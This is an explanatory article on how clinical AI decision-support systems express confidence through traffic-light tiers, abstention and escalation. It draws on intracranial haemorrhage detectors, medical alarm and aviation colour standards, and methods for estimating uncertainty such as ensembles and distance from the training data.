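# Traffic-light confidence tiers and abstention in AI decision support for life-critical settings

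## Why a decision-support system should sometimes decline to answer

A decision-support system is software that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. In medicine, such systems read scans, estimate risks and answer clinicians' questions, and most return an answer for every case they receive. Some also give each output a grade, or tier, that indicates what the user should do with it. Designers often colour the tiers green, amber and red, and a tier can also mean that the system gives no answer.

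When a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall, or with a drooping face and slurred speech, the doctor orders a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head, which shows the brain as a stack of X-ray slices. The urgent question is whether there is bleeding inside the skull. In *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2023) ran a bleed detector over 1,000 consecutive emergency head scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The detector averaged the outputs of four neural networks to estimate the probability of bleeding in each slice, from 0 to 1. A scan was labelled as having a high probability of a bleed or another urgent abnormality if three or more slices scored at least 0.9, and a low probability if at most one slice reached 0.6. Every other scan was labelled "No Prediction". The team compared these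 labels with the reports of neuroradiologists who had not seen them.

| Label | Scans | Urgent abnormality | No urgent abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 103 | 94 | 9 |
| Low probability | 729 | 43 | 686 |
| No Prediction | 168 | 48 | 120 |

Of the 48 scans in the last row, 41 had acute bleeding and 7 had an urgent mass or swelling. (Yoon and colleagues give the share as 32%, which appears to include six masses without urgent findings.) The software played no part in the patients' care, so these counts don't show what doctors would have done with its outputs.

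### Four ways to treat one output

Suppose the software has produced a result for one of these scans. Under *proceed*, the doctor sees the result and uses it with ordinary checks. Under *caution*, the result comes with a warning, and the doctor verifies it before acting, for instance by looking at the slices that scored highest. Under *escalate*, the case goes to a designated person, such as the neuroradiologist on call. Under *abstain*, the software gives no output, and the doctor works from the scan and the patient alone.

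The Boston rule has only three labels, and "No Prediction" combines two of the four states, abstention and escalation. The software abstains, and Yoon and colleagues recommend that a radiologist or other trained reader look at the scan immediately. A hospital could easily adopt the abstention without the escalation, which would leave the scan in the ordinary queue. Patients in this group died within 30 days almost as often as those in the high-probability group (9.0% against 9.5%) and three times as often as those in the low-probability group (3.0%).

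As those death rates show, a setting is life-critical when errors can kill and there is little time to correct them. Reading delays are also most common when staff are stretched, on night shifts and at busy hours, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026). A false alarm takes some of a radiologist's time, but a missed bleed can do far more harm by sending a patient home untreated or, worse, leading to the wrong treatment. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) notes that ruling out a bleed helps doctors decide whether a patient with a suspected stroke can have a clot-dissolving drug. Aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of chemical plants share these conditions. In all these settings, declining to answer can also do harm,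 because waiting for a second opinion takes time that the patient or the crew may not have.

### The basic quantities

A confidence score is the number a system uses to assign a tier. In Boston the scores were the slice probabilities, and the thresholds were the cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.6 that turned them into labels. A score is well calibrated when it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. Of ten patients who each receive 90% confidence of a bleed, nine should have one; if only six do, the score is too high. In the Boston series, 91% of the high-probability scans showed an urgent abnormality, which is close to the 0.9 cut-off but does not show that the scores were well calibrated. The two figures need not match, because the 0.9 is a score for one slice and the 91% is a frequency among whole scans.

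The nine high-probability scans without an urgent abnormality are false positives, and the 43 low-probability scans with one are missed events. Nearly all of the 43 were small bleeds, which is somewhat reassuring, but release (clearing a scan as low-risk with no human review) would have let all of them through. Predictive value is the share of scans with a given label that were labeled correctly. The positive predictive value was 91% (94 of 103) and the negative predictive value was 94% (686 of 729), so the tier error rate was 9% for high-probability scans and 6% for low-probability scans.

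Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer, here 832 of 1,000. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 52 of 832, or 6.3%. If the hospital had forced an answer on the other 168 scans, calling them all low-probability would have added 48 missed events and raised the overall error rate to 10%. Calling them all high-probability would have added 120 false positives and raised it to 17%. A single cut-off inside the middle band would have produced some errors of each kind. Abstaining did lower the error rate, but selective risk means little without coverage, because a developer can lower it at will by having the software answer only the most obvious scans.

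### What average accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy can mislead, largely because it depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the condition is present. Antulov and colleagues tested a commercial bleed detector, RAPID ICH, on 844 emergency scans from a Danish hospital. Sixty-three showed a bleed, a prevalence of 7.5%. The software found 55 of them, missed 8, and raised 203 false alarms, so it was right on 633 scans, or 75%. A program that marked every scan clear would have been right on 781, or 93%, but would have missed every bleed.

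Overall accuracy is close to useless here, and predictive values are more informative. The Danish hospital's software was right 21% of the time when it raised an alert and 98.6% of the time when it did not. A doctor who knows only the 75% overall accuracy would trust alerts far too much and clear results too little. But predictive values also depend on how common bleeds are among the scans. Two earlier validation studies of the same product used collections in which 52% of scans showed a bleed. If the detection rates from Denmark held at that prevalence, 78% of alerts would be correct. The Danish team tested an early version of the product, and later versions have done better in other studies. Even so, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that 40 to 50% of alerts from such tools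 are false in unselected emergency patients.

A predictive value is still an average over everyone with the same label. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial detector on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva, 331 of which showed a bleed. The detector found 84% of the bleeds overall, and 97.7% where a scan showed several kinds of bleeding. Where the only bleed was subdural (under the brain's outer membrane), it found 38 of 65, and only two of the eight old, low-density ones.

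A doctor cannot know the kind of bleed in advance but does know why the patient is being scanned, and the detection rate also varied with that reason. The software found 94% of bleeds when the referral was for a suspected stroke from a blocked vessel and 81% when it was for a suspected bleed. The 84% figure therefore describes the hospital's caseload well but is a rather poor guide to a given patient. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (2022), a review, makes the general point that overall performance figures help to judge a model's effect on a large population but carry no information about confidence in one prediction.

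### The proposal that models should be able to say "I don't know"

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that a medical model should be able to output "I don't know" when its uncertainty about a patient is high, much as a physician with an unusual case asks a colleague. Staff can then bring in human expertise or collect more data. Kompa and colleagues report that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining, and that their developers did not report calibration.

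Kompa and colleagues separate two meanings of "uncertain", a probability near 50% and a probability that is itself unstable. To illustrate the difference, they drew 1,000 resampled versions of a heart-disease dataset, trained a simple risk model on each, and looked at the spread of the predictions for two patients. The first patient's risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the models. The second patient's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. The second prediction is more confident in the sense that it is further from 50%, but it is less stable, so they would flag that patient for more information before anyone decides.

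Most clinical models still report a single risk estimate without its uncertainty, a practice Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) criticize in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. Their example is CRASH, a calculator for patients with head injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48 to 69%. A doctor can use this estimate because every value in the interval is a high risk. If the interval had run from 8 to 89%, the same 59% would be a poor basis for any decision. Riley and colleagues do not want every patient to be told the interval by default, since even a plain 30% risk is hard to explain at a bedside.

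What a system should do with a doubtful output is not fully settled. Kompa and colleagues treat abstention as a signal that a human should look at the case, and the model's output could still appear on the screen. Strictly, that is caution or escalation rather than abstention. Full abstention removes the output, along with anything the doctor might have learned from it.

The proposal also assumes that somebody with better judgement is available and that the model reports high uncertainty on the cases it gets wrong. Such a person is least likely to be available in the places where the software would be most welcome. Kompa and colleagues write that a model *should* report high uncertainty for a patient with mirror-image organs, for data from an unfamiliar hospital, or for an input that somebody has manipulated, but whether a given model does so has to be tested. They cite a benchmark in which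 one popular family of methods gave good uncertainty estimates only on simple datasets.

### From character readers to clinical AI

Engineers studied machines that could decline to answer long before doctors had decision-support software. Chow (1957) designed a machine for reading printed characters and treated the task as a statistical decision with three possible outcomes, error, rejection and correct reading, each with its own weight. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting and showed how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), the field that grew from this work distinguishes two grounds for rejection. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs for which the model cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart, such as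 a faint smear that could be blood or an imaging artefact. Novelty rejection covers inputs too unlike the training data, such as a scan from a machine not represented in that data.

Research on medical testing led to a similar idea. Laboratory and imaging tests produce some results that are neither positive nor negative, and researchers have often failed to report them as such. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) recounts early proposals by Simel and by Feinstein to give these results their own row in the results table, as in the Boston table above. The practice spread slowly. Of 120 studies of a CT test for the heart's arteries, 109 included some results that nobody could evaluate, and only 26 reported enough data to fill in the extra row.

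How a study counts inconclusive results changes how accurate a test appears. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) recommends a deliberately harsh method, "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as an error. Applied to Boston, it turns 52 errors in 832 scans into 220 in 1,000. That is surely too harsh for software that sends the scans it declines to a radiologist, but it is a fair warning about a system that declines cases without referring them to anyone.

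A middle zone has no natural size. Landsheer applied three published methods for drawing one to the same test for iron deficiency, and they left 39%, 72% and 88% of patients without a verdict. The method with the largest zone starts from how serious each kind of error is. Its designers would accept one missed patient per thousand negative results, but three mistaken diagnoses in ten positive ones. A test of only moderate strength can meet limits like these for very few patients.

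Clinical AI draws on both lines of work, and Yoon and colleagues explicitly based their "No Prediction" group on suggestions by Kompa and colleagues. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a monitor that compares a bleed detector's output with those of five independent models and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty when the radiologist reads the scan.

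Language models make it harder to decide when a system should abstain, because they can produce a fluent answer to almost any question. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave such models multiple-choice medical questions in four versions: as written, with an added option to abstain, with key facts deleted, and with both changes. In most models, adding the option raised uncertainty far more than deleting facts did, although deleting facts should have raised it sharply if uncertainty tracked the information in the question. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little. The test included GPT-4.1, which is much less capable than the models of late 2026, and exam questions differ greatly from decisions on a hospital ward. The result still suggests that a model's readiness to abstain can depend more on the form of the question than on whether the question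 is answerable.

Recent proposals focus on what should happen after a system declines to answer. *CURE-AI*, a conceptual framework from November 2026, would have software turn its uncertainty into a clinical action, such as obtaining a missing test, re-examining the patient later or handing the case to a human. That requires knowing where the uncertainty came from. Fan (2025) observes in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* that a surgeon may want to know whether the doubt comes from a flaw in the image or from a shortage of data on similar patients, and a single confidence score cannot distinguish the two.

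## What a colour can stand for

A red label beside a scan result could mean that the patient is in danger and the user should act quickly, or that the software is probably wrong and the user should doubt the result. Designers have used green, amber and red for at least five things: how severe the harm could be, how likely the event is, how confident the system is in its output, what the user should do, and whether anyone should use AI for the task.

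### Five meanings for the same colours

Emergency services often use colour for severity. *DispatchRAG* (2026) describes a system that drafts emergency dispatch plans from videos of traffic accidents, using the four-colour scale of an emergency-call protocol. Red covers the most time-critical cases, such as a suspected cardiac arrest or an unconscious pedestrian. Yellow covers people who should reach a hospital within about two hours. Green covers people who still need an examination, and only white means no medical attention is needed. Other systems rank severity without relying on a traffic light. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* describes AlertWatch AC, which prioritises each alert by what could happen if nobody responds and how soon.

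A colour can also stand for the probability of one particular event. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) tested a screen for intensive care nurses that shows each patient's risk of cardiac arrest as a score from 0 to 100. The score has a white border up to 40, a yellow one from 41 to 70 and a red one above that. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 70 need not mean a 70% chance of cardiac arrest.

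A colour can stand for the system's confidence in its output. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, proposes a traffic light for exam questions written by AI. A question is green, and goes straight into the question bank, if the system is at least 90% confident that it tests the intended kind of thinking and several other checks find no problem. Other questions go to a human reviewer or are discarded. The colour does not depend on how serious the question's subject is.

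Cockpit alert colours stand for the response a pilot should make. In 14 CFR 25.1322, the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022) reserves red for conditions that need the crew's immediate awareness and response. Amber or yellow is for conditions that also need immediate awareness but allow a later response.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) assigns a colour to each use of AI. Green uses, such as summarizing a chart for a clinician to review, need only standard professional oversight. Yellow uses, such as risk alerts and imaging prioritization, need guardrails, including local validation and mandatory human review. Red uses, such as autonomous diagnosis and prescribing, should wait for formal evidence and governance. The colour of a use stays the same from patient to patient, so using a bleed detector to move urgent scans up the queue is yellow even when a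 confidence label would mark the detector's result green.

Some labels mix these meanings. In AI Consult, a safety net for clinics in Kenya, red marks a "high probability or severity of harm", according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

### Four hard cases

Suppose a ward uses software to predict which patients will die within a day, and a designer wants to add a coloured label to each prediction. The table shows the colour each case would get if red meant a high probability of death, low confidence in the prediction, or the need for an urgent response.

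| Case | Probability of death | Confidence in the output | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% risk, typical patient | Red | Green | Red, if treatment could still help |
| 50% risk, perfectly calibrated | Amber | Green for the risk figure, red for a yes-or-no answer | Red |
| 2% risk, patient unlike any in the training data | Green | Red | Amber: examine the patient |
| A vital sign is missing | No valid colour | Red, or no output | Amber: take the measurement |

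Under either of the other two meanings, all of these cases would get the same colour. A label for the severity of the event would always be red, because the event is death in every row. A label for permission would always be yellow, because risk alerts are a yellow use in the scheme of Abdelqader and colleagues.

The possible meanings of a colour conflict most clearly when the software is nearly certain that a patient will die. The software is very probably right, so a confidence label would be green, and a nurse who took green to mean "safe" would walk past a dying patient. The prediction also doesn't determine the response. If the patient has chosen comfort care, a 97% risk of death may call for a conversation with the family and no emergency team.

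If a 50% risk estimate is perfectly calibrated, half of the patients who receive it will have the outcome, so a label for confidence in the estimate could reasonably be green. But if the software has to answer yes or no, it will be wrong for about half of those patients, so a label for confidence in the answer should be red. The designer therefore has to decide which output the label describes. The doubt about the yes-or-no answer is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from the ambiguity of the case and that training on more patients with the same measurements would not remove it. This doubt is not a reason to wait, since a 50% risk of death within a day is an emergency.

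The 2% risk is the most misleading of the four. Patients with mechanical heart pumps have pulses and blood pressures that do not behave like other people's. A model trained without such patients can still return a very low risk for one of them, and a label computed from that risk alone would be green. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from the model's lack of relevant data. Fan calls the extreme case, in which a patient lies outside the training data altogether, distributional uncertainty. To catch it, the system needs some measure of how similar the patient is to the training data, separate from the predicted risk.

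A missing vital sign fits neither category well, because a nurse can often measure it in a minute. The cardiac arrest score that Oh and colleagues tested uses blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature, the patient's age and the times of the measurements. If the breathing rate is missing, a designer could have such software fill in a typical value, reuse an old one or withhold the score. Filling in a typical value is risky because it makes an unchecked patient look normal. The reason for the gap matters too. A sensor may have slipped off, or staff may have skipped the measurement because the patient seemed well or because they were busy with resuscitation.

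### Whether clinicians want the doubts kept apart

The difference between aleatoric and epistemic doubt would matter little if doctors reviewed both kinds of case in the same way. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined this by surveying 136 US clinicians with authority to prescribe (102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and 4 physician assistants). Respondents imagined that an AI agent that prescribes new drugs had sent them a case because its confidence was low. In the aleatoric scenario, several drugs were clinically defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the epistemic scenario, the training data rarely included patients with this profile. The survey did not use either term.

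Most respondents (59.8%) said the two scenarios needed fundamentally different approaches to review, while 9.8% saw only minor differences, 22.7% would review both in the same way, and 7.6% were unsure. When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% wanted the screen to show a summary of the competing options with a confidence value for each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. When similar patients were rare in the training data, 36.9% wanted the summary of options and 46.9% wanted only the clinical data.

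LaRocco and colleagues had predicted a shift in this direction, and they argue for showing no recommendation at all when the model lacks relevant data, since a clinician may follow a suggestion that has no validated basis. But fewer than half of the respondents chose to see no recommendation, and some wrote that they wanted both the options and the plain data. The survey measured what clinicians prefer, which may differ from what helps them catch errors, and most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system. Real patients can also raise both kinds of doubt at once, as LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge.

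The same survey suggests that it matters whether the confidence behind a label is accurate. Respondents compared the safety of two agents with that of an agent that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant "about the same". An agent that escalated on calibrated confidence averaged 3.71, and one that escalated on uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06. On average, then, they rated uncalibrated escalation as less safe than no escalation, perhaps because the cases it didn't escalate would seem to have been cleared. Two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a calibrated rule. Support for prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was low in any case, at 5% or less for every category except refills of low-risk drugs, where it reached 23.5% for patients without complex conditions.

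### Escalating and abstaining

In both of those scenarios, a clinician already had the case, and the only decision left was whether to show them a recommendation. A designer can choose to withhold a recommendation from the screen (abstention) without changing who receives the case (escalation), and vice versa.

| | Case stays with the user | Case goes to a designated person |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | Proceed or caution | Escalate with a suggestion |
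| Output withheld | Abstain | Abstain and escalate |

Developers often blur abstention and escalation. *AT-CXR* (2025), which describes a triage system for chest X-rays, uses "abstained" for cases that the system queues for human intervention with a suggested label and a rationale. The system is escalating these cases with a suggestion, so the person who opens one still sees the label and may rely on it, which full abstention would prevent.

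Abstaining without escalating has the opposite weakness, because it spares the user a bad suggestion but doesn't get anyone else to look at the patient. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, defines escalation more fully than most. The system routes an uncertain or unsafe output to appropriate clinical or administrative staff and records the outcome of their review. Without such a record, a hospital can't tell whether anyone responded. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a simpler precaution in a triage system with critical, urgent and routine classes. Cases that the model could not classify go above the urgent and routine ones in the queue, so that a failed classification does not lengthen a patient's wait.

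The word "escalate" is ambiguous. In the alarm standard for medical devices, it means raising an alarm's priority or making it seem more urgent. *KinyaMed* uses it in much the same sense for a layer of fixed rules that can raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. A team that builds escalation in this sense may produce a louder signal for the same overworked nurse.

Escalation can also shift responsibility. LaRocco and colleagues asked who would be to blame if a patient had a serious drug reaction after the AI escalated a case and the clinician agreed with its choice. Respondents blamed the clinician less when the AI had reported high confidence than when it had reported low confidence, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The effect is small, but it suggests that a confidence label can affect how people assign blame as well as help the clinician decide.

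Three colours are too few to show proceed, caution, escalate and abstain separately. If amber covers both caution and escalation, the doctor on the ward cannot tell whether to check the result or wait for a specialist, and the doctor and the specialist may each assume that the other is checking it. If red covers both escalation and abstention, as with the Boston bleed detector's "No Prediction", the label looks the same whether a neuroradiologist has the scan or nobody does. If abstention has no colour, a user may mistake the blank for an all-clear or a broken connection.

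Splitting amber from yellow to make a fourth state won't work either. The European aviation regulator's *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (EASA, 2011) holds that the two colours are too similar to carry different meanings. Labels shown to patients need further care, however many colours are used. A patient who reads "routine" may conclude that it is safe to stay at home, so *KinyaMed* gives patients in all three classes a message with the same structure, ending with an instruction on seeking further help.

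### The colours already on the ward and in the cockpit

Red and yellow already have fixed meanings in the rooms where a new label is introduced. IEC 60601-1-8, the International Electrotechnical Commission's alarm standard for medical devices, bases an alarm's priority on how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come if nobody dealt with the cause (IEC, 2006).

| Harm if nobody responds | Within seconds to several minutes | After several to many minutes | After many minutes to hours |
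|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

A high-priority light is red and flashes quickly, and it means the operator must respond immediately. A medium-priority light is yellow and flashes slowly, and it means the operator must respond promptly. A low-priority light is steady cyan or yellow, and it means the operator must be aware of the condition. Green is not an alarm colour. The scheme is older than the standard, since ISO's *Anaesthesia and respiratory care alarm signals* (1992) already used red for emergencies and yellow for abnormal conditions. The current edition of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2006), amended in 2020, still defines alarm categories by urgency.

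Confidence plays only a minor part in this scheme. When manufacturers set an alarm's priority, they should consider how reliably it detects the real event, but severity and speed come first. The standard also notes that an alarm can be false. A red light therefore indicates how quickly a nurse should respond if the danger is real, without assuring the nurse that it is real.

The standard does cover systems that cannot answer. It separates alarms about equipment from alarms about the patient, and its examples of equipment alarms include a disconnected sensor and "an algorithm that cannot classify or resolve the available data". These alarms get their priority from the same table as any other. The missing breathing rate would then produce a message that identifies the problem, in a colour that shows how quickly somebody should fix it. This is a better model for abstention than a traffic light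 because it keeps the reason for not answering separate from the urgency of the problem.

The flight-deck rule is stricter about colour. Below warnings and cautions it has a third level, advisories, which can be any colour except red or green. It also limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Updating Flight Crew Alerting Standards* (2009), this limit is meant to reduce human errors that arise from those uses.

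In safety rules, green generally means all is well. The US rule for large helicopters, *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* in the Code of Federal Regulations, assigns green to "safe operation lights". Norway's labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, lists "no danger" among the meanings of green on workplace signs.

### When a confidence label borrows alarm colours

Suppose a hospital installs software that labels its outputs green for "probably right" and red for "probably wrong", on a ward where alarms follow the IEC colours. A red light on the monitor means the nurse should act within seconds or minutes, but a red label on the software's output nearby means the nurse should not act on that output. When the software is nearly certain that a patient's heart is about to stop, it labels that prediction green, while the alarm for the same patient should be red.

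Switching between two colour schemes can confuse people even when both stand for urgency. The monitoring screen that Oh and colleagues tested marks alarm severity with red, flashing yellow and steady yellow, while the nurses' previous system used red, yellow and cyan. The IEC table allows either. Shortly after a 15-minute training session, only 73% of the 22 nurses correctly confirmed the severity of an alarm, and the researchers attributed errors partly to the change of colours. They expect training and practice to reduce the problem. The test was small, took place in a simulated ward and did not involve confidence labels. Still, a colour that takes on an entirely different meaning would probably be harder to learn than one that moves up or down a scale.

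Some cockpit displays used red "failure flags" for conditions that needed no response from the pilot, such as a weak navigation signal. Like a low-confidence label, such a flag marks information that is absent or doubtful. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation differences in addressing Flight Crew Alerting 25.1322* (2021) records that the European aviation regulator considered these uses of red a breach of the colour rule, while the American, Canadian and Brazilian regulators accepted some of them. The team approved a common policy in February 2023. Under this policy, any indication of an abnormal condition on the pilot's main display in future designs counts as an alert and has to follow the urgency colours.

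Hospitals have no equally firm rule for AI labels. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, explains that the IEC alarm standard does not cover systems that offer only information or advice, although this depends on a signal's purpose rather than the name its maker gives it. A red confidence label may therefore be lawful and still confuse staff. For devices it does cover, the standard requires information signals to look different from alarm signals at a distance of one metre.

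A designer of any clinical software could meet that test by reserving red and yellow for alarms and showing confidence in words, with a number where one helps. Words can also include the reason for the doubt. The same amber light might appear for "few similar patients in the training data" and "breathing rate missing", although the first calls for a colleague's judgement and the second for a nurse to count the patient's breaths.

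## Where the confidence score comes from

A label can show why an answer is uncertain only if the score behind it responds to that kind of uncertainty. No system can check its answer against the truth while the patient is waiting, so every confidence score measures something that tends to accompany correct answers, such as a high output probability or agreement between models. Each of these measures misses some errors, and the hardest to catch is a confident error that all the models share.

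### The model's own output probability

Most medical classifiers already produce a number that can serve as a confidence score. A simple classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results into a total *z*, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives 99.3%. The last layer of a neural network does much the same.

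This score requires no extra computation and reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because a patient whose measurements fit both answers gets a total near zero and a probability near 50%. It is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty, as with the heart-pump patient's 2% risk, because the formula does not account for how many similar patients were in the training data. Extreme measurements can even push the probability towards 0 or 100%.

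*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a brain-bleed detector that attaches a confidence score to each result. Treating every result below 60% as suspect would have sent 73 more scans, or 2.46% of the total, to a radiologist. Among the other scans, the detector's AUC was 0.865, compared with 0.797 for the whole set. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But the detector's confidence was above 60% for 16 of the 19 bleeds it missed, so the cut-off would have flagged only three.

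### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several versions of a model and measure how far their answers differ. Kompa and colleagues did this in their heart-disease example by training each version on resampled data. A deep ensemble instead starts each version from different random weights, and Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The versions tend to agree on kinds of patients that are common in the training data and to differ on rare ones, where each version has to extrapolate.

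Suppose five models all give one patient a 50% risk. For a second patient, two models give 5% and three give 80%. The average is 50% for both patients, but the doubt looks aleatoric for the first and epistemic for the second. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability is, quantifies the difference. A 50% average has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. For the first patient, the five models' own entropies also average 1 bit, so disagreement adds nothing. For the second, the models' entropies average 0.55 bits, and the remaining 0.45 bits come from disagreement.

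In practice the gain can be small. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on BioGPT, a biomedical language model they had adapted to predict from discharge notes which patients would die within seven days of leaving hospital. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better. The model scored 0.032 with neither method, 0.029 with a five-member ensemble and 0.034 with dropout. All the versions used the same frozen language model to process the notes, so their predictions could differ because they weighed the extracted information differently, but not because of anything the language model had failed to extract.

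### Distance from the training data

Another way to look for epistemic uncertainty is to measure how closely a new patient resembles the patients in the training data. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a rare cancer. Its model uses CT scans to sort tumours of the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, into low-risk and high-risk grades. The hospital had only 132 patients from 2010 to 2024, 85 of them low-risk and 47 high-risk. The team trained the model on 100 of them and tested it on the other 32, where it was 75% accurate.

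The final model uses two features, how close the tumour is to a sphere and a measure of its brightness on the scan (the 90th percentile of intensity). Each patient is therefore a point on a two-dimensional graph. The distance between two patients is the difference in the first feature plus the difference in the second, known as the Manhattan distance. For a new patient, the software finds the nearest low-risk and the nearest high-risk training patient. The uncertainty score for a class is then

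(distance to the nearest patient in that class)² ÷ (distance to the nearest patient in the other class).

A score near 0 means the patient closely resembles someone in that class. The software assigns the class with the lower score, even if the model predicted a different one. In all three examples given by Van Daalen and colleagues, the model itself had predicted high risk.

| Patient | Model's probability of high risk | Distance to nearest low-risk patient | Distance to nearest high-risk patient | Class with the lower score | True class |
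|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.19 | 0.28 | Low | Low |
| 2 | 70% | 0.19 | 0.34 | Low | High |
| 3 | 98% | 3.83 | 0.51 | High | Low |

The score corrected the model's error for patient 1, replaced a right answer with a wrong one for patient 2, and supported a confident error for patient 3. The three patients were picked as illustrations, so they are little evidence of how often each outcome occurs, but the third case shows a flaw in the formula. Patient 3 was 0.51 from the nearest high-risk case, compared with a median distance of 0.19 within the high-risk group. The low-risk patients were so much further away that dividing by 3.83 brought the score down to 0.07, lower than the 0.13 for patient 1, who was far closer to a neighbour.

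Van Daalen and colleagues show the same failure in a diagram. Their "Case B" lies far from every training patient, but its score is still acceptable because it is clearly closer to one class than to the other. They suggest comparing each patient with several neighbours instead of one, or giving more weight to empty regions of the graph. They also note that the score covers only epistemic uncertainty and is unsuitable where aleatoric uncertainty matters a great deal.

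The traffic light compares the patient's distance to the nearest training patient with the distances within that training patient's class, without the division. The tier is green below the median, amber from the median to the 75th percentile, and red above that. The team tried it on a 67-year-old man with prostate cancer whose scan had incidentally shown a 19 by 28.5 mm lump in the front of the chest. The model gave a 10% probability of high risk. The nearest low-risk patient was 0.21 away, just above the low-risk median of 0.20, so the result was amber, "exercise caution". The doctors received the prediction and its tier together, treated the prostate cancer and decided to watch the lump. There is no later pathology to check the prediction against.

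The same rule, based on plain distance, would have made patient 3, the outlier that the score accepted, red, since a distance of 0.51 is well above the high-risk group's 75th percentile of 0.38. But it would also have made patient 2's wrong low-risk result green, because 0.19 is just under the low-risk median. Distance cannot detect an error in a patient who looks familiar, and with only two features, many patients will look familiar but differ in some other way that matters.

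A difference of 0.01 separates green from amber, which also shows why van Daalen and colleagues warn against a "magic cutoff". Their example is a fixed value that doctors have used on another kind of scan (PET) to tell benign from malignant lesions, even though the reading varies with the scanner, the patient's size and blood sugar. They advise against generic thresholds for traffic lights and want each clinic to tune its own to the model, the disease and the consequences of a mistake.

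### A separate monitoring model

A hospital that buys commercial software usually can't retrain it, see its training data or read its internal scores. The hospital can still compare the software's answers with those of other models, as in the Stanford policy brief's example. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ensembled Monitoring Model built at Stanford for this purpose. The team trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 head scans from a public competition. Each network independently classifies a scan as showing a bleed or not, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial detector.

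Fang and colleagues turned the count into three tiers, shown in green, yellow and red in their charts. When the detector reports a bleed, five agreeing networks give "increased" confidence, three or four give "similar" confidence, and two or fewer give "decreased" confidence. When the detector reports no bleed, five agreeing networks again give increased confidence, one to four give similar confidence, and zero give decreased confidence.

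Each tier has a suggested action. With increased confidence, the radiologist can trust the result more than usual, and with similar confidence, about as much as usual. With decreased confidence, the radiologist may set the result aside and read the scan by the conventional protocol. This last action resembles abstention, except that the radiologist may already have seen the output. None of the actions is escalation, because the scan stays with the same reader.

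The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which (45%) showed a bleed. The detector was right on 80% of all scans. In the increased tier, where all five networks agreed with the detector, it was right on 91.5% (1,479 of 1,617). It was right on 65% of the rest (848 of 1,302).

| Detector's answer | Networks agreeing | Scans | Detector right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five | 653 | 632 | 97% |
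| Bleed | Four or fewer | 190 | 151 | 79% |
| No bleed | All five | 964 | 847 | 88% |
| No bleed | Four or fewer | 1,112 | 697 | 63% |

The rows for four or fewer combine the similar and decreased tiers. Accuracy was lowest in the decreased tier for both kinds of answer.

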